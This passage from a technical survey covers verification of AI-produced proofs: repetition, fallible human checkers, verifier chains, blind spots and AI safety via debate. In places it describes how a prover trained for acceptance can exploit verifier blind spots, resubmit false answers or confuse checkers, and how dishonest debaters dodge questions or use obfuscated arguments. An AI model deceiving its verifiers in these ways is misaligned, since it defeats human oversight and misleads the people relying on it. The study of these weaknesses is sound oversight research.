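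Raz later showed, in *A Counterexample to Strong Parallel Repetition*, that the factor εᶜ cannot in general be improved to ε. In his example, two provers claim to have coloured a ring of m points with two colours so that neighbours always differ, which is impossible because m is odd. The verifier asks each prover for the colour of one point, choosing either the same point for both or two neighbours. At best, the provers fail on one of the 2m possible pairs of questions, so the error is 1 − 1/(2m). For a ring of 101 points, 202 sequential runs reduce the error to about 37%. A comparable reduction in parallel takes on the order of 10,000 runs, because the number needed grows with m² rather than m.

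*A Tight Parallel Repetition Theorem for Partially Simulatable Interactive Arguments* (2021) gives a common reason why it is hard to prove that parallel repetition lowers the error for bounded provers and for separated provers. The proof has to show how a cheater in a single run could simulate a successful execution of all the runs. A bounded prover may lack the computing power to do this, and separated provers cannot communicate to do it together.

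### Which case an AI prover falls under

Whether parallel repetition can fail for a language model depends on which provers the soundness proof covers, not just on the model's limited computing power. Freivalds' test and sumcheck are sound against every prover, including a language model, so k parallel runs leave an error of at most sᵏ. The weaker results matter when the soundness proof assumes a limit on the prover, such as that it can't break a code or pass messages between two copies of itself.

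A learned verifier may have only an error rate measured on particular models, not a proven bound on its error, and then none of these theorems applies. If the verifier puts ten questions in one prompt, the prover can choose its answers together, as Feige's provers do.

A user who controls the model can avoid the problem by again using fresh copies, one copy (or one pair) for each run. If such copies pass one run with probability at most s, they pass all k runs with probability at most sᵏ, and the runs can still happen at the same time.

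### Blind spots

All these bounds assume that the verifier has some chance of catching the error in every run. Suppose instead that a fraction b of the false claims it receives lie in its blind spot, and that each of the others passes a run with probability s. After k runs, the average chance that a false claim survives is

b + (1 − b)sᵏ.

With b = 0.05 and s = 0.5, the error falls at first and then stops falling.

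| Runs | Error with a 5% blind spot | Error without a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 50% |
| 5 | 8.0% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 5.1% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 5.0% | 0.0001% |

A single run hardly reveals the blind spot. Someone who measured a 52.5% pass rate and assumed it applied to every false claim would expect about 0.16% of them (0.525¹⁰) to pass all ten runs. The true figure is about 32 times higher. To detect the blind spot, researchers have to test the same false claims repeatedly and see whether some always pass.

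The value of b depends on the prover as well as the verifier. Training a prover to get its claims accepted can push b towards 1 even if the verifier stays the same.

### Deliberation with a fallible human

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, analyse repeated checks by a person who makes mistakes. They assume that the prover, a language model, has unlimited computing power and that the person can ask at most T rounds of questions. The claim stays fixed throughout. Each round is either a check that passes or fails, or a request for clarification, which uses up the round but counts as neither a pass nor a failure. The review ends in rejection if a check fails or the rounds run out.

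The running example is the model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The claim breaks down into J requirements, such as that two sessions with the same speaker must not overlap. In each round, the organiser picks one requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. If the schedule has a conflict, the organiser picks a violated requirement with probability at least 1/J, whatever entries the model returns.

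Three numbers describe a round:

- q is the largest probability that a false claim passes the check when the person carries it out correctly. In the example, q = 1 − 1/J.
- c is the smallest probability that the person carries it out correctly.
- a is the smallest probability that an honest model gives an adequate answer when the claim is true.

A mistaken check might always pass, so the probability that a false claim passes a round is at most

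q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

For Freivalds' test with a person who is right 90% of the time, q = 0.5 and c = 0.9, so q̄ = 0.55.

The person keeps a score that starts at 1 and multiplies it by 1/q̄ after each passed check. To hold the chance of accepting a false claim to δ, they accept only when the score reaches 1/δ, which is 20 when δ = 0.05. A reliable person running Freivalds' test would double the score with each pass and reach 32 after five passes. A person with c = 0.9 would reach only 19.9 after five and would need a sixth.

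### What the bounds guarantee

Zhang and colleagues prove that a false claim has at most a δ chance of ever reaching the threshold, however the model adapts its answers. A false claim passes each check with probability at most q̄. Passing multiplies the score by 1/q̄ and failing sets it to zero, so the expected score never rises above 1. By Ville's inequality, a non-negative score of this kind has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ.

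If the claim is true and the model is honest, the probability of acceptance is at least the product of a × c over the rounds needed to reach the threshold. For six rounds with a = 1 and c = 0.9, this lower bound is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. The person's mistakes make more checks necessary and can also cause each check to reject a true claim.

Neither result assumes that rounds are independent, but both require their bounds to hold after every possible history, including histories with mistakes that nobody noticed. The bound c must also hold for the particular answer the model has just given, even if the model worded it to confuse. If a person misreads a symbol in the first round and will misread it the same way every time, the chance of a correct check after that first mistake is zero, however good the person's average record. The theorem assumes that there are no such blind spots and offers no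 way to find them. Zhang and colleagues warn that a success rate averaged over people, rounds or tasks is not evidence for the bound they need.

The condition on q is more flexible because the person can follow up on suspicious answers as long as some checks remain random. If a random check happens with probability λ and catches a false claim with probability ρ, then q = 1 − λρ, even if the other questions catch nothing.

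### Stopping early or after a fixed number of checks

Stopping an ordinary test as soon as the results look good can make it unreliable. In the 100-run test above, a false claim passes the first run up to 40% of the time, and a verifier that accepted as soon as the pass rate exceeded 60% would then accept it immediately. The running score allows early stopping because its guarantee covers the whole review.

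Zhang and colleagues compare this rule with a fixed-length review in which every check must pass. In one illustration, q = 0.2, a = 1, and c starts at 0.985 and falls by 0.001 each round as the person tires. The aim is to accept false claims at most 10% of the time and true ones at least 80% of the time.

| Checks | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least | Meets both targets |
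|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 98.5% | no |
| 2 | 4.5% | 96.9% | yes |
| 11 | 1 in 21 million | 80.1% | yes |
| 12 | 1 in 95 million | 78.0% | no |

Every length from 2 to 11 meets both targets. Early stopping accepts after the second pass, so here it is the same as a fixed review of two checks. More generally, when the bounds are known in advance, early stopping provably meets both targets whenever some fixed length does. A longer fixed review is useful only to someone who wants fewer false acceptances than the target requires and is willing to reject more true claims in exchange.

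Sometimes no review length guarantees that both kinds of error will be low. For a schedule with 100 requirements and c = 0.9, a review of only random checks needs 332 passes to reduce false acceptances to 5%. If only a fifth of the checks are random, it needs 1,663. By then the bound on accepting a true claim is practically zero, and checking all 100 requirements once would take less work. A reader who samples steps at random has the same difficulty with a proof that has one bad step among 100. Sumcheck avoids this difficulty because a false polynomial differs from the true one at almost every point.

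Several small checks can still be better than one large one. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways for a person to check a product of two 20 × 20 matrices with the same total effort. Multiplying the matrices directly is exact in principle, but the person is assumed to do it correctly only 93.8% of the time, and so could accept a false product 6.2% of the time. Five runs of Freivalds' test lower this to 3.3% and accept a true product at least 91.1% of the time. If the targets are to accept a false product at most 5% of the time and a true one at least 90% of the time, only Freivalds' test meets both, and only with exactly five runs. This result depends on assumed figures for human reliability that nobody has measured. If direct multiplication were half as taxing as assumed, it would also meet both targets.

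### From an ideal verifier to a fallible one

In an earlier version of this work, *Human-LLM Deliberation as an Interactive Zero-knowledge Proof Protocol*, Zhang and Sedoc (2025) claimed much stronger guarantees for long conversations. They treated the person as an "Effective Verifier" and proved that the dialogue works as an interactive proof. According to the 2026 paper, those guarantees assumed an idealised verifier and independent rounds.

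In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) give bounds of the same ideal kind. After T rounds, the verifier accepts a true claim with probability at least 1 − pᵀ and a false one with probability at most qᵀ, where p is the chance that a round on a true claim ends in another challenge. If p and q are both 1/2, ten rounds bring both errors below 0.1%. They say that such guarantees do not carry over to off-the-shelf language models, which can miss a flawed argument or reject a sound one, so they measure how well their own model-to-model version works.

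In the ideal version, extra rounds make the verifier more likely to accept a true claim, because each round is another chance to convince it. The newer version allows for mistakes, so each extra round is instead another chance for a true claim to fail. If a and c are both 0.95, a true claim is guaranteed only a 36% chance of acceptance after ten rounds.

The verifier could tolerate some failures by using a threshold, as in the 80% and 40% example. If a and c are 0.95 and q is 0.5, a true claim passes at least 90% of checks and a false one passes at most 52.5%, so 100 checks would bring both error rates below 0.1%. A program could easily run that many checks, but few people would.

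The newer guarantee also covers only one review of one fixed claim. If the prover revises a rejected answer and resubmits it, the new review has its own chance of error. With δ = 0.05, a prover that submits 20 false answers has up to a 64% chance of getting at least one accepted, even though the verifier stays within its 5% error limit on each review.

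## Theory: what a second verifier adds to the first

Repetition runs the same verifier many times. A second verifier can instead check what the first one did. Complexity theorists have combined verifiers this way since the early 1990s, mainly to reduce how much of a proof a verifier has to read.

Their method works on a *probabilistically checkable proof* (PCP), a written proof in a special format. The verifier reads a few randomly chosen positions in the proof, then accepts or rejects. A true claim has a proof that always passes, while any purported proof of a false claim fails with at least some fixed probability. The prover must write the whole proof before the verifier chooses where to look, so it can't adapt its answers to the questions.

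### How proof composition works

Arora and Safra (1998) showed in *Probabilistic Checking of Proofs* that every claim with an ordinary proof a computer can check in polynomial time also has a PCP. To check this PCP, the verifier reads a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the claim's length. The main tool was a way of combining two verifiers, now called *proof composition*.

*Lecture 5* (Harsha and Fefferman, 2007) splits a verifier's work into two parts. The verifier first uses its coins to choose some positions in the proof and a test that the symbols there must pass. It then reads those symbols and applies the test. The second part is itself a proof-checking problem, and PCPs make it possible to check the symbols without reading them all, so a second verifier can take over this part with the help of an extra proof.

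This literature calls the first-level verifier the *outer* verifier and the second-level verifier the *inner* verifier, as in the tutorial notes *Limits of Approximation Algorithms* (2010). The names can mislead because the inner verifier gives the final verdict.

Ben-Sasson, Goldreich and colleagues (2005), in *Robust PCPs of Proximity, Shorter PCPs and Applications to Coding*, set out the combined procedure:

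1. Toss the outer verifier's coins to get a list of positions and a test, but don't read the positions.
2. Give the inner verifier the full description of the test. It may look up individual symbols at the listed positions.
3. Find the extra proof that goes with this outcome of the coins. The prover has written one for every possible outcome, each claiming that the symbols pass the test.
4. Let the inner verifier toss its own coins and read a few symbols from the original proof and the extra one. Accept if it accepts.

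The prover can write these extra proofs only if the verifier's coin tosses alone determine which positions it reads. The verifier therefore cannot choose its second position after seeing the first symbol. Arora and Safra say that their Composition Lemma relies crucially on this condition.

### Why the first test must be robust

The inner verifier has to check the symbols that are actually in the proof, so an ordinary PCP is the wrong tool. It would show only that some set of symbols could pass the test, which, as *Lecture 8* (Moshkovitz and Grinshpun, 2010) points out, is always true. The inner verifier saves nothing if it reads all the actual symbols, but if it reads only a few, it will usually miss a single wrong one.

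The solution is to weaken the requirement on the inner verifier and strengthen the one on the outer verifier. The inner verifier must still reject symbols that are *far* from passing, meaning that more than a fraction δ of them would have to change, but it may accept symbols that narrowly fail. Ben-Sasson and colleagues call this kind of proof system a *PCP of proximity*.

The outer verifier must then be *robust*, meaning that when the claim is false, the symbols it randomly selects would often still fail its test however a fraction ρ of them were changed. The two verifiers can be combined if δ is at most ρ, because every robust failure is then far enough from passing for the inner verifier to detect.

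For example, let the outer verifier choose 1,000 bits and require the first 500 to match the last 500. This test is so simple that the inner verifier needs no extra proof. It picks one of the first 500 bits at random and compares it with the corresponding bit in the last 500. If the halves differ in only one place, the inner verifier finds the mismatch one time in 500. But if at least 100 bits would have to change to make the halves match, at least 100 of the 500 pairs differ, and the inner verifier finds a mismatch at least one time in five by reading two bits.

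Without robustness, adding an inner verifier would gain little. When the outer verifier reads q bits, a false proof might fail its check by only one bit. Ben-Sasson and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much an inner verifier must read to notice such a small deviation, and in this case the bound is proportional to q. Designers can protect robustness with error-correcting codes, which write each symbol as a longer string so that the strings for different symbols differ in many places.

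### How the errors combine

Suppose the outer verifier's coins lead to a robust failure with probability at least ε₁, and the inner verifier then rejects with probability at least ε₂. The combined verifier rejects a false claim with probability at least ε₁ε₂, so its soundness error is at most

1 − ε₁ε₂.

In the example, if ε₁ is 1/2 and ε₂ is 1/5, the combined verifier may catch a false claim only one time in ten. If it makes ten comparisons instead of one, ε₂ rises to 89% and the overall detection rate to about 45%. It then reads 20 bits rather than 1,000.

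When the two errors are small, the bound on the combined error is close to their sum. For example, errors of 5% and 3% give a combined error of at most 7.85%. Moshkovitz and Grinshpun analyse a variant in which the inner verifier also works out one randomly chosen symbol from the extra proof and compares it with the original. They bound the combined error by the sum of the two verifiers' errors and a third term, which accounts for the chance that this comparison succeeds even though the symbols are far from passing.

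Adding a second verifier reduces how much of the proof has to be read, but it never makes the test stricter. Whenever the symbols read by the outer verifier would pass its test, the prover can write an extra proof that the inner verifier accepts, so any false proof that would fool the outer verifier can also fool the pair. Moshkovitz and Grinshpun start with a verifier that reads a number of symbols polynomial in log n. One composition reduces this to a polynomial in log log n, and another reduces it to a constant. *Ideals, Macaulay Bases, and PCPs* (2025) reaches a constant with a single composition of two versions of the same basic PCP. Ben-Sasson and colleagues note that reading three bits is enough to reject false claims almost half the time.

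Composition has a limitation with AI verifiers: it establishes only what the first verifier would have decided, not whether it would have been right. A neural network's verdict is the result of a long calculation, so in principle a prover could supply a short proof that the network accepted a certain argument. If the network missed an error in that argument, the short proof would still be valid.

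### Proofs that earlier proofs passed

A very long calculation raises a similar problem, because a proof of its latest result has to cover everything that came before. In *Incrementally Verifiable Computation or Proofs of Knowledge Imply Time/Space Efficiency*, Valiant imagines a calculation that takes humanity many generations. Each generation passes on the current state of the calculation and a proof that this state is correct. A complete record of the work would serve as a proof, but the record would keep growing, and so would the time needed to check it.

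*Incrementally verifiable computation* keeps proofs short by merging them. Suppose one proof shows that a calculation leads from state 0 to state 1, and another shows that it leads from state 1 to state 2. The prover then writes a third proof, no longer than either, showing that the prover has seen two proofs that the verifier accepts. The prover can discard the first two and later merge the third with another in the same way. Whoever receives the result checks one short proof instead of the whole tree of earlier ones.

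The phrase "has seen" is essential because proofs this short can't be sound against a prover with unlimited computing power. Many convincing proofs of false claims exist, though they are almost impossible to find, so proving that a convincing proof *exists* doesn't show that the claim is true. Valiant therefore uses *proofs of knowledge*, which show that the prover had the earlier proof. Formally, there must be an *extractor*, a procedure that recovers the earlier proof from any prover that can produce the later one. Applying the extractor level by level recovers the individual steps of the calculation.

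Each extraction can take many times longer than running the prover it is applied to, so the running time grows with each level. Merging proofs in pairs limits this growth because 1,024 steps then need only ten levels.

The guarantee covers only provers with limited computing power. It also assumes that a public string of random bits can replace an idealised random function in Valiant's construction, which he calls a very strong assumption. Afshar and Goyal's *Verifiable Streaming Computation and Step-by-Step Zero-Knowledge* later presented a related system for calculations on data that arrives bit by bit, based on more standard assumptions.

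As with composition, mistakes at the bottom survive. If the first verifier wrongly accepts a step, every later proof correctly attests to that acceptance.

### When both verifiers make mistakes

Two language models that check a proof written in ordinary prose have no proved error bounds to combine. The second model's contribution depends on which of the first model's verdicts it reviews.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 proofs, 100 are flawed. The first verifier flags 80 of the flawed proofs and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 sound ones. Its *precision*, the share of flags that are correct, is 80 out of 170, or 47%. It accepts the other 830 proofs, including 20 flawed ones.

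Now a second verifier reviews the 170 flags. It confirms 90% of the real flaws and 20% of the spurious ones, which leaves 72 correct flags and 18 mistaken ones. Precision rises to 80%. But the second verifier also clears 8 flawed proofs that the first one caught, so missed flaws rise from 20 to 28.

If the second verifier instead examines the 830 accepted proofs, and again flags 90% of flawed proofs and 20% of sound ones, it catches 18 of the 20 remaining flawed proofs and rejects another 162 sound ones.

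| Arrangement | Flaws missed | Sound proofs rejected | Precision of flags | Accepted proofs that are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First verifier alone | 20 | 90 | 47% | 2.4% |
| Second reviews the flags | 28 | 18 | 80% | 3.1% |
| Second examines the accepted proofs | 2 | 252 | 28% | 0.3% |

The direction of these changes doesn't depend on the numbers. A verifier that reviews only flags can only remove them, so it can't reduce the number of missed flaws, and one that reviews only accepted proofs can't reduce the number of sound proofs rejected. Someone who plans to rely on the accepted theorems needs a review of the accepted proofs, even though here that means reading 830 proofs instead of 170. Reviewing flags suits a developer who wants to train a model on criticism that is usually correct, which is the purpose of the meta-verifier in DeepSeekMath-V2.

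If the second verifier reads all 1,000 proofs and its verdict is always final, it catches 90 flaws and rejects 180 sound proofs. The first verifier then contributes nothing, unless its comments help the second one notice more.

A second verifier can also judge the first verifier's objection correctly and still let a flawed proof through. For example, the first verifier may object to a valid third step when the error is in the seventh. A second verifier that checks only the objection will rightly dismiss it and miss the error. Someone therefore has to read the rest of the proof before accepting it.

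### Shared blind spots

The figures for the accepted proofs assume that the second verifier does as well on the 20 flaws the first one missed as on any others. Those flaws are likely to be harder, and some may lie in a blind spot that both verifiers share. If 10 of them do, the second verifier catches only 9 of the other 10, so it misses 11 flaws instead of 2. Neither adding verifiers with the same blind spot nor rerunning one verifier could bring that number below 10.

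When the second verifier reviews only flags, the shared blind spot does not change the number of missed flaws, which stays at 28. The first verifier never flags those proofs, so the second never reviews them. Shared false alarms, however, reduce the gain in precision. Both verifiers might, for instance, wrongly treat a certain theorem as requiring an extra condition. If this error caused 45 of the 90 spurious flags, the second verifier would confirm all 45 and 9 of the rest. Precision would then rise only to 57%, not 80%.

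This kind of overlap is a particular concern when the same model fills every role. For example, in *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers*, Le Duc and Liberti (2025) used different instances of gpt-5 as provers and verifiers. Separate instances can answer without seeing each other's answers, which is enough for the fresh-copy method of questioning a prover, but they still have the same training.

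### How many mistakes a verifier makes while learning

A second verifier can also improve the first by correcting its verdicts. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies how many mistakes a verifier makes before it learns from these corrections to judge arguments properly.

The learner starts with a finite set H of candidate verifiers. Each candidate is a rule for deciding whether a step follows from the problem and the steps before it, and one of them is always right. The learner receives arguments one at a time, in an order that an adversary may choose. For each argument, the learner must name the first faulty step or say there is none. An oracle, such as a human expert, then reveals the correct answer. The oracle acts as a second-level verifier that reviews every verdict and never errs.

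If both kinds of error are allowed, the learner can go by majority vote, accepting a step when most of the remaining candidates accept it. After each mistake, it discards the candidates that were wrong, which are at least half of those remaining. Starting with 1,024 candidates, it makes at most ten mistakes, since log₂ 1,024 = 10.

A learner that must never accept a faulty step can accept a step only if every remaining candidate accepts it, so one mistaken candidate is enough to make it reject a sound argument. In the worst case, each mistake eliminates only one candidate, and the learner makes |H| − 1 = 1,023 mistakes.

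In the worst case, only one of 1,024 arguments is faulty, and each candidate rejects a different argument. Whichever argument the learner sees, some remaining candidate rejects it, so the learner must reject it too. The oracle then reveals that the argument was sound, which eliminates only one candidate.

Balcan and colleagues also work out what happens if the learner may accept a limited number of faulty arguments. For 1,024 candidates, their formula gives these upper limits:

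| False acceptances allowed | Mistakes of both kinds, at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 |
| 1 | 44 |
| 2 | 18 |
| 3 | 12 |
| 9 | 10 |

Most of the difference comes from allowing the learner a single false acceptance. This helps even more in the worst case just described, because the learner can accept everything until it comes across the faulty argument, and accepting that argument is its only mistake.

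Some sets of rules are easy to learn without any false acceptances. Balcan and colleagues give the example of a puzzle in which a farmer ferries items across a river and some moves are forbidden. The learner starts by accepting only the moves listed as allowed, and adds another each time the oracle corrects a wrong rejection. With ten moves whose status is undisclosed, there are 1,024 possible sets of rules, but the learner makes at most ten mistakes, all of them wrong rejections. It makes so few because each correction establishes a fact that it can reuse in every later argument.

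### Using the trained verifier to improve a prover

A verifier trained in this way can make a weak prover much more reliable. A prover that gets each step right half the time, given that the earlier steps are right, completes a 20-step argument without error about once in a million attempts. If a verifier checks each step as it appears, the prover can retry that step until it passes. With a perfect verifier and up to 20 attempts per step, the chance that the prover fails to complete the argument is about 1 in 50,000.

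Balcan and colleagues prove a version of this for verifiers that are still imperfect after training. The combined system either produces an argument or answers "I don't know". The chance of a wrong argument depends only on the verifier's false acceptances, while false rejections mostly lead to more "I don't know" answers. The guarantee covers new problems from the same source as the training problems, with a small probability that training fails.

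The verifier has to learn from its own mistakes, because training it only on transcripts of a perfect verifier can leave it unprepared for what follows them. Balcan and colleagues construct a prover that behaves normally until the verifier rejects a correct step, after which it often proposes a faulty step that it would otherwise almost never use. A perfect verifier never rejects a correct step, so its transcripts don't contain this behaviour.

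Two of the assumptions are hard to satisfy for proofs in ordinary prose. Nobody knows whether any candidate in a given set is always right, and the oracle has to review acceptances as well as flags. A learner corrected only on its flags would never be corrected for accepting a faulty proof.

### Who checks the last verifier?

*Verify to Amplify* assumes that its oracle is right. In practice the oracle would be a person or program that can make mistakes, so someone would have to check it too. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (Yampolskiy, 2016) collects several statements of this objection. Cristian Calude and his co-authors wrote that each agent who checks a proof needs another to check the checking, until nobody is left to ask, and that all of them could have made a mistake. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie compared the problem to Juvenal's question about who will guard the guards.

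Yampolskiy also considers a verifier that checks itself, which is often suggested as a way to end the regress. He observes that an error in such a verifier could make it wrongly report that it is correct. He concludes that certainty is impossible and that adding verifiers can only bring the probability of correctness closer to 100%.

The last part is too optimistic if the verifiers share blind spots, because lengthening the chain won't catch flaws that they all miss.

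One reply to the objection is that some verifiers can be easier to check than others. A chain can start with a large, unreliable model and end with a small, exact program, such as the kernel of Lean, which checks the steps of a formal proof. People can inspect such a program once and then use it for any number of proofs. They still have to trust the computer it runs on and check that the formal statement means what they intended. But these are narrower tasks than deciding whether a long argument is correct, and they don't become harder as the argument gets longer.

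When the last verifier can't be an exact program, the alternative is to measure how often it errs. That requires knowing which proofs are flawed without relying on another verifier, and one way to know is to insert errors into sound proofs on purpose. If the verifier catches all 300 inserted errors, chosen at random from one type, one can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of errors of that type. The result doesn't extend to other types, including those that a prover learns to make because they get past the verifier.

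Comparing two verifiers seems to give an estimate of how many real flaws both have missed. In the count above, suppose both read all 1,000 proofs separately and experts settle which flags are correct. The first verifier finds 80 flaws. The second finds 90, including 72 (90%) of the first one's 80. If the two err independently, the second has found about 90% of all the flaws, which puts the total at 100, the correct figure.

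If 10 flaws lie in a blind spot that both verifiers share, the second verifier finds only 81 flaws, and the two still have 72 in common. The same calculation then gives an estimated total of 90, which omits the 10 flaws that neither verifier can detect.

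## Theory: questions that only human judgement can settle

The exact protocols described so far check claims that both parties can write out as a computation. Many claims about informal mathematics can't be written out this way, because a step may count as sound only if a competent reader finds it convincing. That reader serves as an oracle, and because an expert's time is expensive, the important measure is the number of judgements the verifier has to collect.

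### Why sumcheck fails with a referee

Suppose an informal proof has four steps, labelled (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). A referee would give each step the value 1 if it contains an error and 0 if it doesn't. Call the four values a, b, c and d. The prover claims that they add up to 0.

Sumcheck deals with sums of this kind, but at the end the verifier has to calculate the function at a random point such as (2,3). No step has that label, so there is nothing to show the referee. The verifier could fit a polynomial to the referee's four values:

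a(1 − x)(1 − y) + b(1 − x)y + cx(1 − y) + dxy.

At (2,3) this equals 2a − 3b − 4c + 6d, which depends on all four judgements. To calculate it, the verifier would have to ask the referee about every step, and then it would no longer need the prover. In the earlier sumcheck example, the verifier avoided this work because it had a short formula for g, but nobody has such a formula for a referee's judgements.

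### Proofs that relativise

A result *relativises* if it stays true when the prover and the verifier can both consult the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. IP = PSPACE does not relativise. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) report in *How to Avoid Debate* that the alignment team at AISI thinks an interactive proof result must relativise to be relevant to AI safety.

The team offers this rule as a heuristic for cases where the verifier is a person or something equally hard to write down. If an exact verifier is available, as it is for formal proofs and self-proving models, techniques that don't relativise can also work. Someone might also find a safety application that breaks the rule, which would be welcome because such techniques are often stronger. Relativising is also not enough by itself, because an oracle that both parties can consult represents the limits of human intuition but not the limits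 of the machine's.

### One bad step in a thousand

According to Chen and colleagues, Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan proved in 2025 that no relativising interactive proof with a single prover can work efficiently for all computations. The difficulty arises when the result depends on every oracle answer being right.

To see why, suppose an informal proof has 1,000 steps and the referee would approve all but one. The prover claims that all 1,000 are sound, and it can defend this claim by behaving exactly as an honest prover would if the referee approved the bad step too. A verifier with completeness 1 accepts an honest prover whose steps are all sound, so it will also accept this prover unless it happens to ask the referee about the bad step.

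If the verifier can make only 100 judgements and the bad step is equally likely to be anywhere, it finds that step at most 10% of the time, so the prover gets the false claim accepted at least 90% of the time, regardless of the verifier's other questions. Limiting the prover's computing power doesn't help, since cheating takes no more computation than answering honestly.

The argument assumes that the referee's opinion of one step can't be worked out from the others. In a real proof some steps resemble one another, so an expert may do better than random sampling. But the theorem rules out a method that works for every oracle.

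### Two provers on opposite sides

A second prover can help if it is rewarded when the first one loses. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems to debate each other in a zero-sum game. Two agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.

In the 1,000-step example, the opposing prover identifies the bad step and the verifier consults the referee about that step alone, so one judgement is now enough.

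Irving and colleagues draw an analogy with complexity theory, where debate with optimal play can answer any question in PSPACE. Every such question can be written as a question about a game: is there a first move such that, for every reply, there is a second move, and so on, after which some final condition holds? One debater chooses the moves and the other chooses the replies. The judge checks only whether the final condition holds for the moves they made. That condition may include questions for a referee, because they concern real positions in the game rather than points like (2,3), so the result relativises.

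Debate gives weaker soundness, because a false claim fails only if the second prover can refute it and does so. Chen and colleagues object that debate requires two models with equal abilities and proper incentives, one of which tells the truth. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Two copies of one model have equal abilities, but if both accept the same false lemma, neither will challenge it.

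### Cross-examination in a debate

A debater can also avoid defeat by being vague. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes experiments at OpenAI in late 2019 in which people debated tricky physics questions. The researchers wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes' reading. Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with capable, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or steered the discussion away from the weak part of their case.

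The researchers therefore moved to a stricter format:

1. Each debater supports a position with two to four short claims.
2. Each debater raises objections to the other's argument.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection to their own argument.
4. A new round begins on one of the challenged objections. As a precaution, the researchers let the dishonest debater choose which one.
5. When no challenged objections remain, or the debate reaches a preset number of rounds, the judge decides the last dispute. Whoever wins it wins the whole debate.

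Cross-examination was added because ambiguous words remained a problem. Instead of making an argument, a debater may ask a question about something the opponent wrote earlier. A copy of the opponent, restored to the moment just after it wrote that text, answers the question, so it can't adapt its answer to what happened later. The questioner may ask the question several times, perhaps ten, and choose which answer to show the judge.

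In one illustration, the dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The dispute narrows to whether there are five primes up to 10, and then to whether there are two "between 5 and 10". If this range includes 5, there are two, but the debater has already counted 5 among the primes up to 5. If it excludes 5, only 7 is left. Under cross-examination, the debater says that the range excludes 5, so the honest debater attacks the claim that it contains two primes. Had the answer included 5, the honest debater would have attacked the step that adds the two counts.

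In the earlier two-prover test, the verifier chose a random question for the second copy. Here the opponent chooses the question, so an opponent that has identified a weak point in the argument can ask about it directly.

Barnes and colleagues say that cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of claims with exponentially long proofs. Babai, Fortnow and Lund reached the same class with two provers that cannot communicate, but their protocol uses sumcheck and, unlike debate with cross-examination, does not relativise.

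Cross-examination helps with long computations whose intermediate states are too large for a judge to read. Suppose the dishonest debater gives a false final state for a computation of 2ⁿ steps. The honest debater asks for the state halfway through and attacks whichever half contains an error, and they keep halving the interval until one step is left. Without cross-examination, the dishonest debater can describe each state vaguely and settle the details later to suit the half under attack. With it, the honest debater can question copies of the dishonest debater from the start of the debate, which don't know which half that will be. If the copies answer consistently, they fix every detail of every state in advance; otherwise, the honest debater can show the judge two conflicting answers.

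This reasoning assumes that the honest debater knows what the other debater knows, including how the other would answer. Barnes and colleagues also suspect that the game has no stable solution. A debater does best if its copies agree with one another but the opponent can't predict them, and training might not converge under those incentives.

### Arguments too long for either debater

The original theory allowed the debaters unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, developed a version for provers that run in polynomial time, with a verifier that does much less work. Their motivating example is a model that drafts a long legal contract. Having a lawyer read every passage would cost too much for a single piece of training feedback, but a second model can point the lawyer to the passage it disputes.

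The second model still has to find the flaw, and sometimes it can't. A dishonest debater could defend the false claim that 8,051 is prime by saying that no number from 2 to 45 divides it, and that no number from 46 to 89 does either. An honest debater who knows that 83 is a factor attacks the second claim.

A fast test can show that a 600-digit number isn't prime without revealing a factor. Both debaters then know that the claim is false, but neither knows which half of the range contains a factor. The honest debater has to guess each time the range is divided. If the range contains only one factor, the chance of guessing correctly ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024. A wrong guess leads to a range with no factor, where the dishonest debater's claim is true.

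Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. The honest debater may have a good argument of their own, such as the fast test, but the judge may never rule on it if the dishonest debater can choose which dispute to pursue. Elizabeth Barnes ran into the problem when she played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was fairly sure that the dishonest argument was wrong, but couldn't find the mistake.

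A judge could refuse every argument that is too long for the debaters to search. Barnes points out, in a comment on the later work below, that this protects soundness but reduces completeness, because the judge also rejects honest arguments of the same length.

### Estimating where the error is

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) makes the second debater an estimator, which only has to express reasonable uncertainty about where the flaw might be, not find it.

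The prover, Alice, breaks a claim into smaller ones, and the estimator, Bob, gives the probability that each is true. Alice picks one of the smaller claims and says whether Bob's figure for it is too high, too low or correct. She then breaks up that claim in the next round. In each round, the judge checks whether Bob's new figures are consistent with his previous one. If Alice said the previous figure was too high or too low, she gains if the new figures are inconsistent with it in the direction she predicted, and loses otherwise. If she said it was correct, she neither gains nor loses. In the last round, the judge decides directly whether the remaining claim is true. Bob's reward is always the negative of Alice's.

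In the prime-number example, Bob can say that each half of the range has a 50% chance of containing the factor. If Alice doesn't know where the factor is, she can't tell whether 50% is too high or too low, so on average she gains nothing. Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that an estimator with computing power similar to Alice's can always find figures that she can't distinguish from the truth. A dishonest prover's expected reward is then close to zero, while an honest one can guarantee a minimum reward.

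That second guarantee requires the argument to be *stable*, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the smaller claims can't overturn the main claim. An argument is stable when it has enough independent pieces of evidence. If three independent pieces each have a 90% chance of being right, the majority is right about 97% of the time, and a slight change in the 90% makes little difference.

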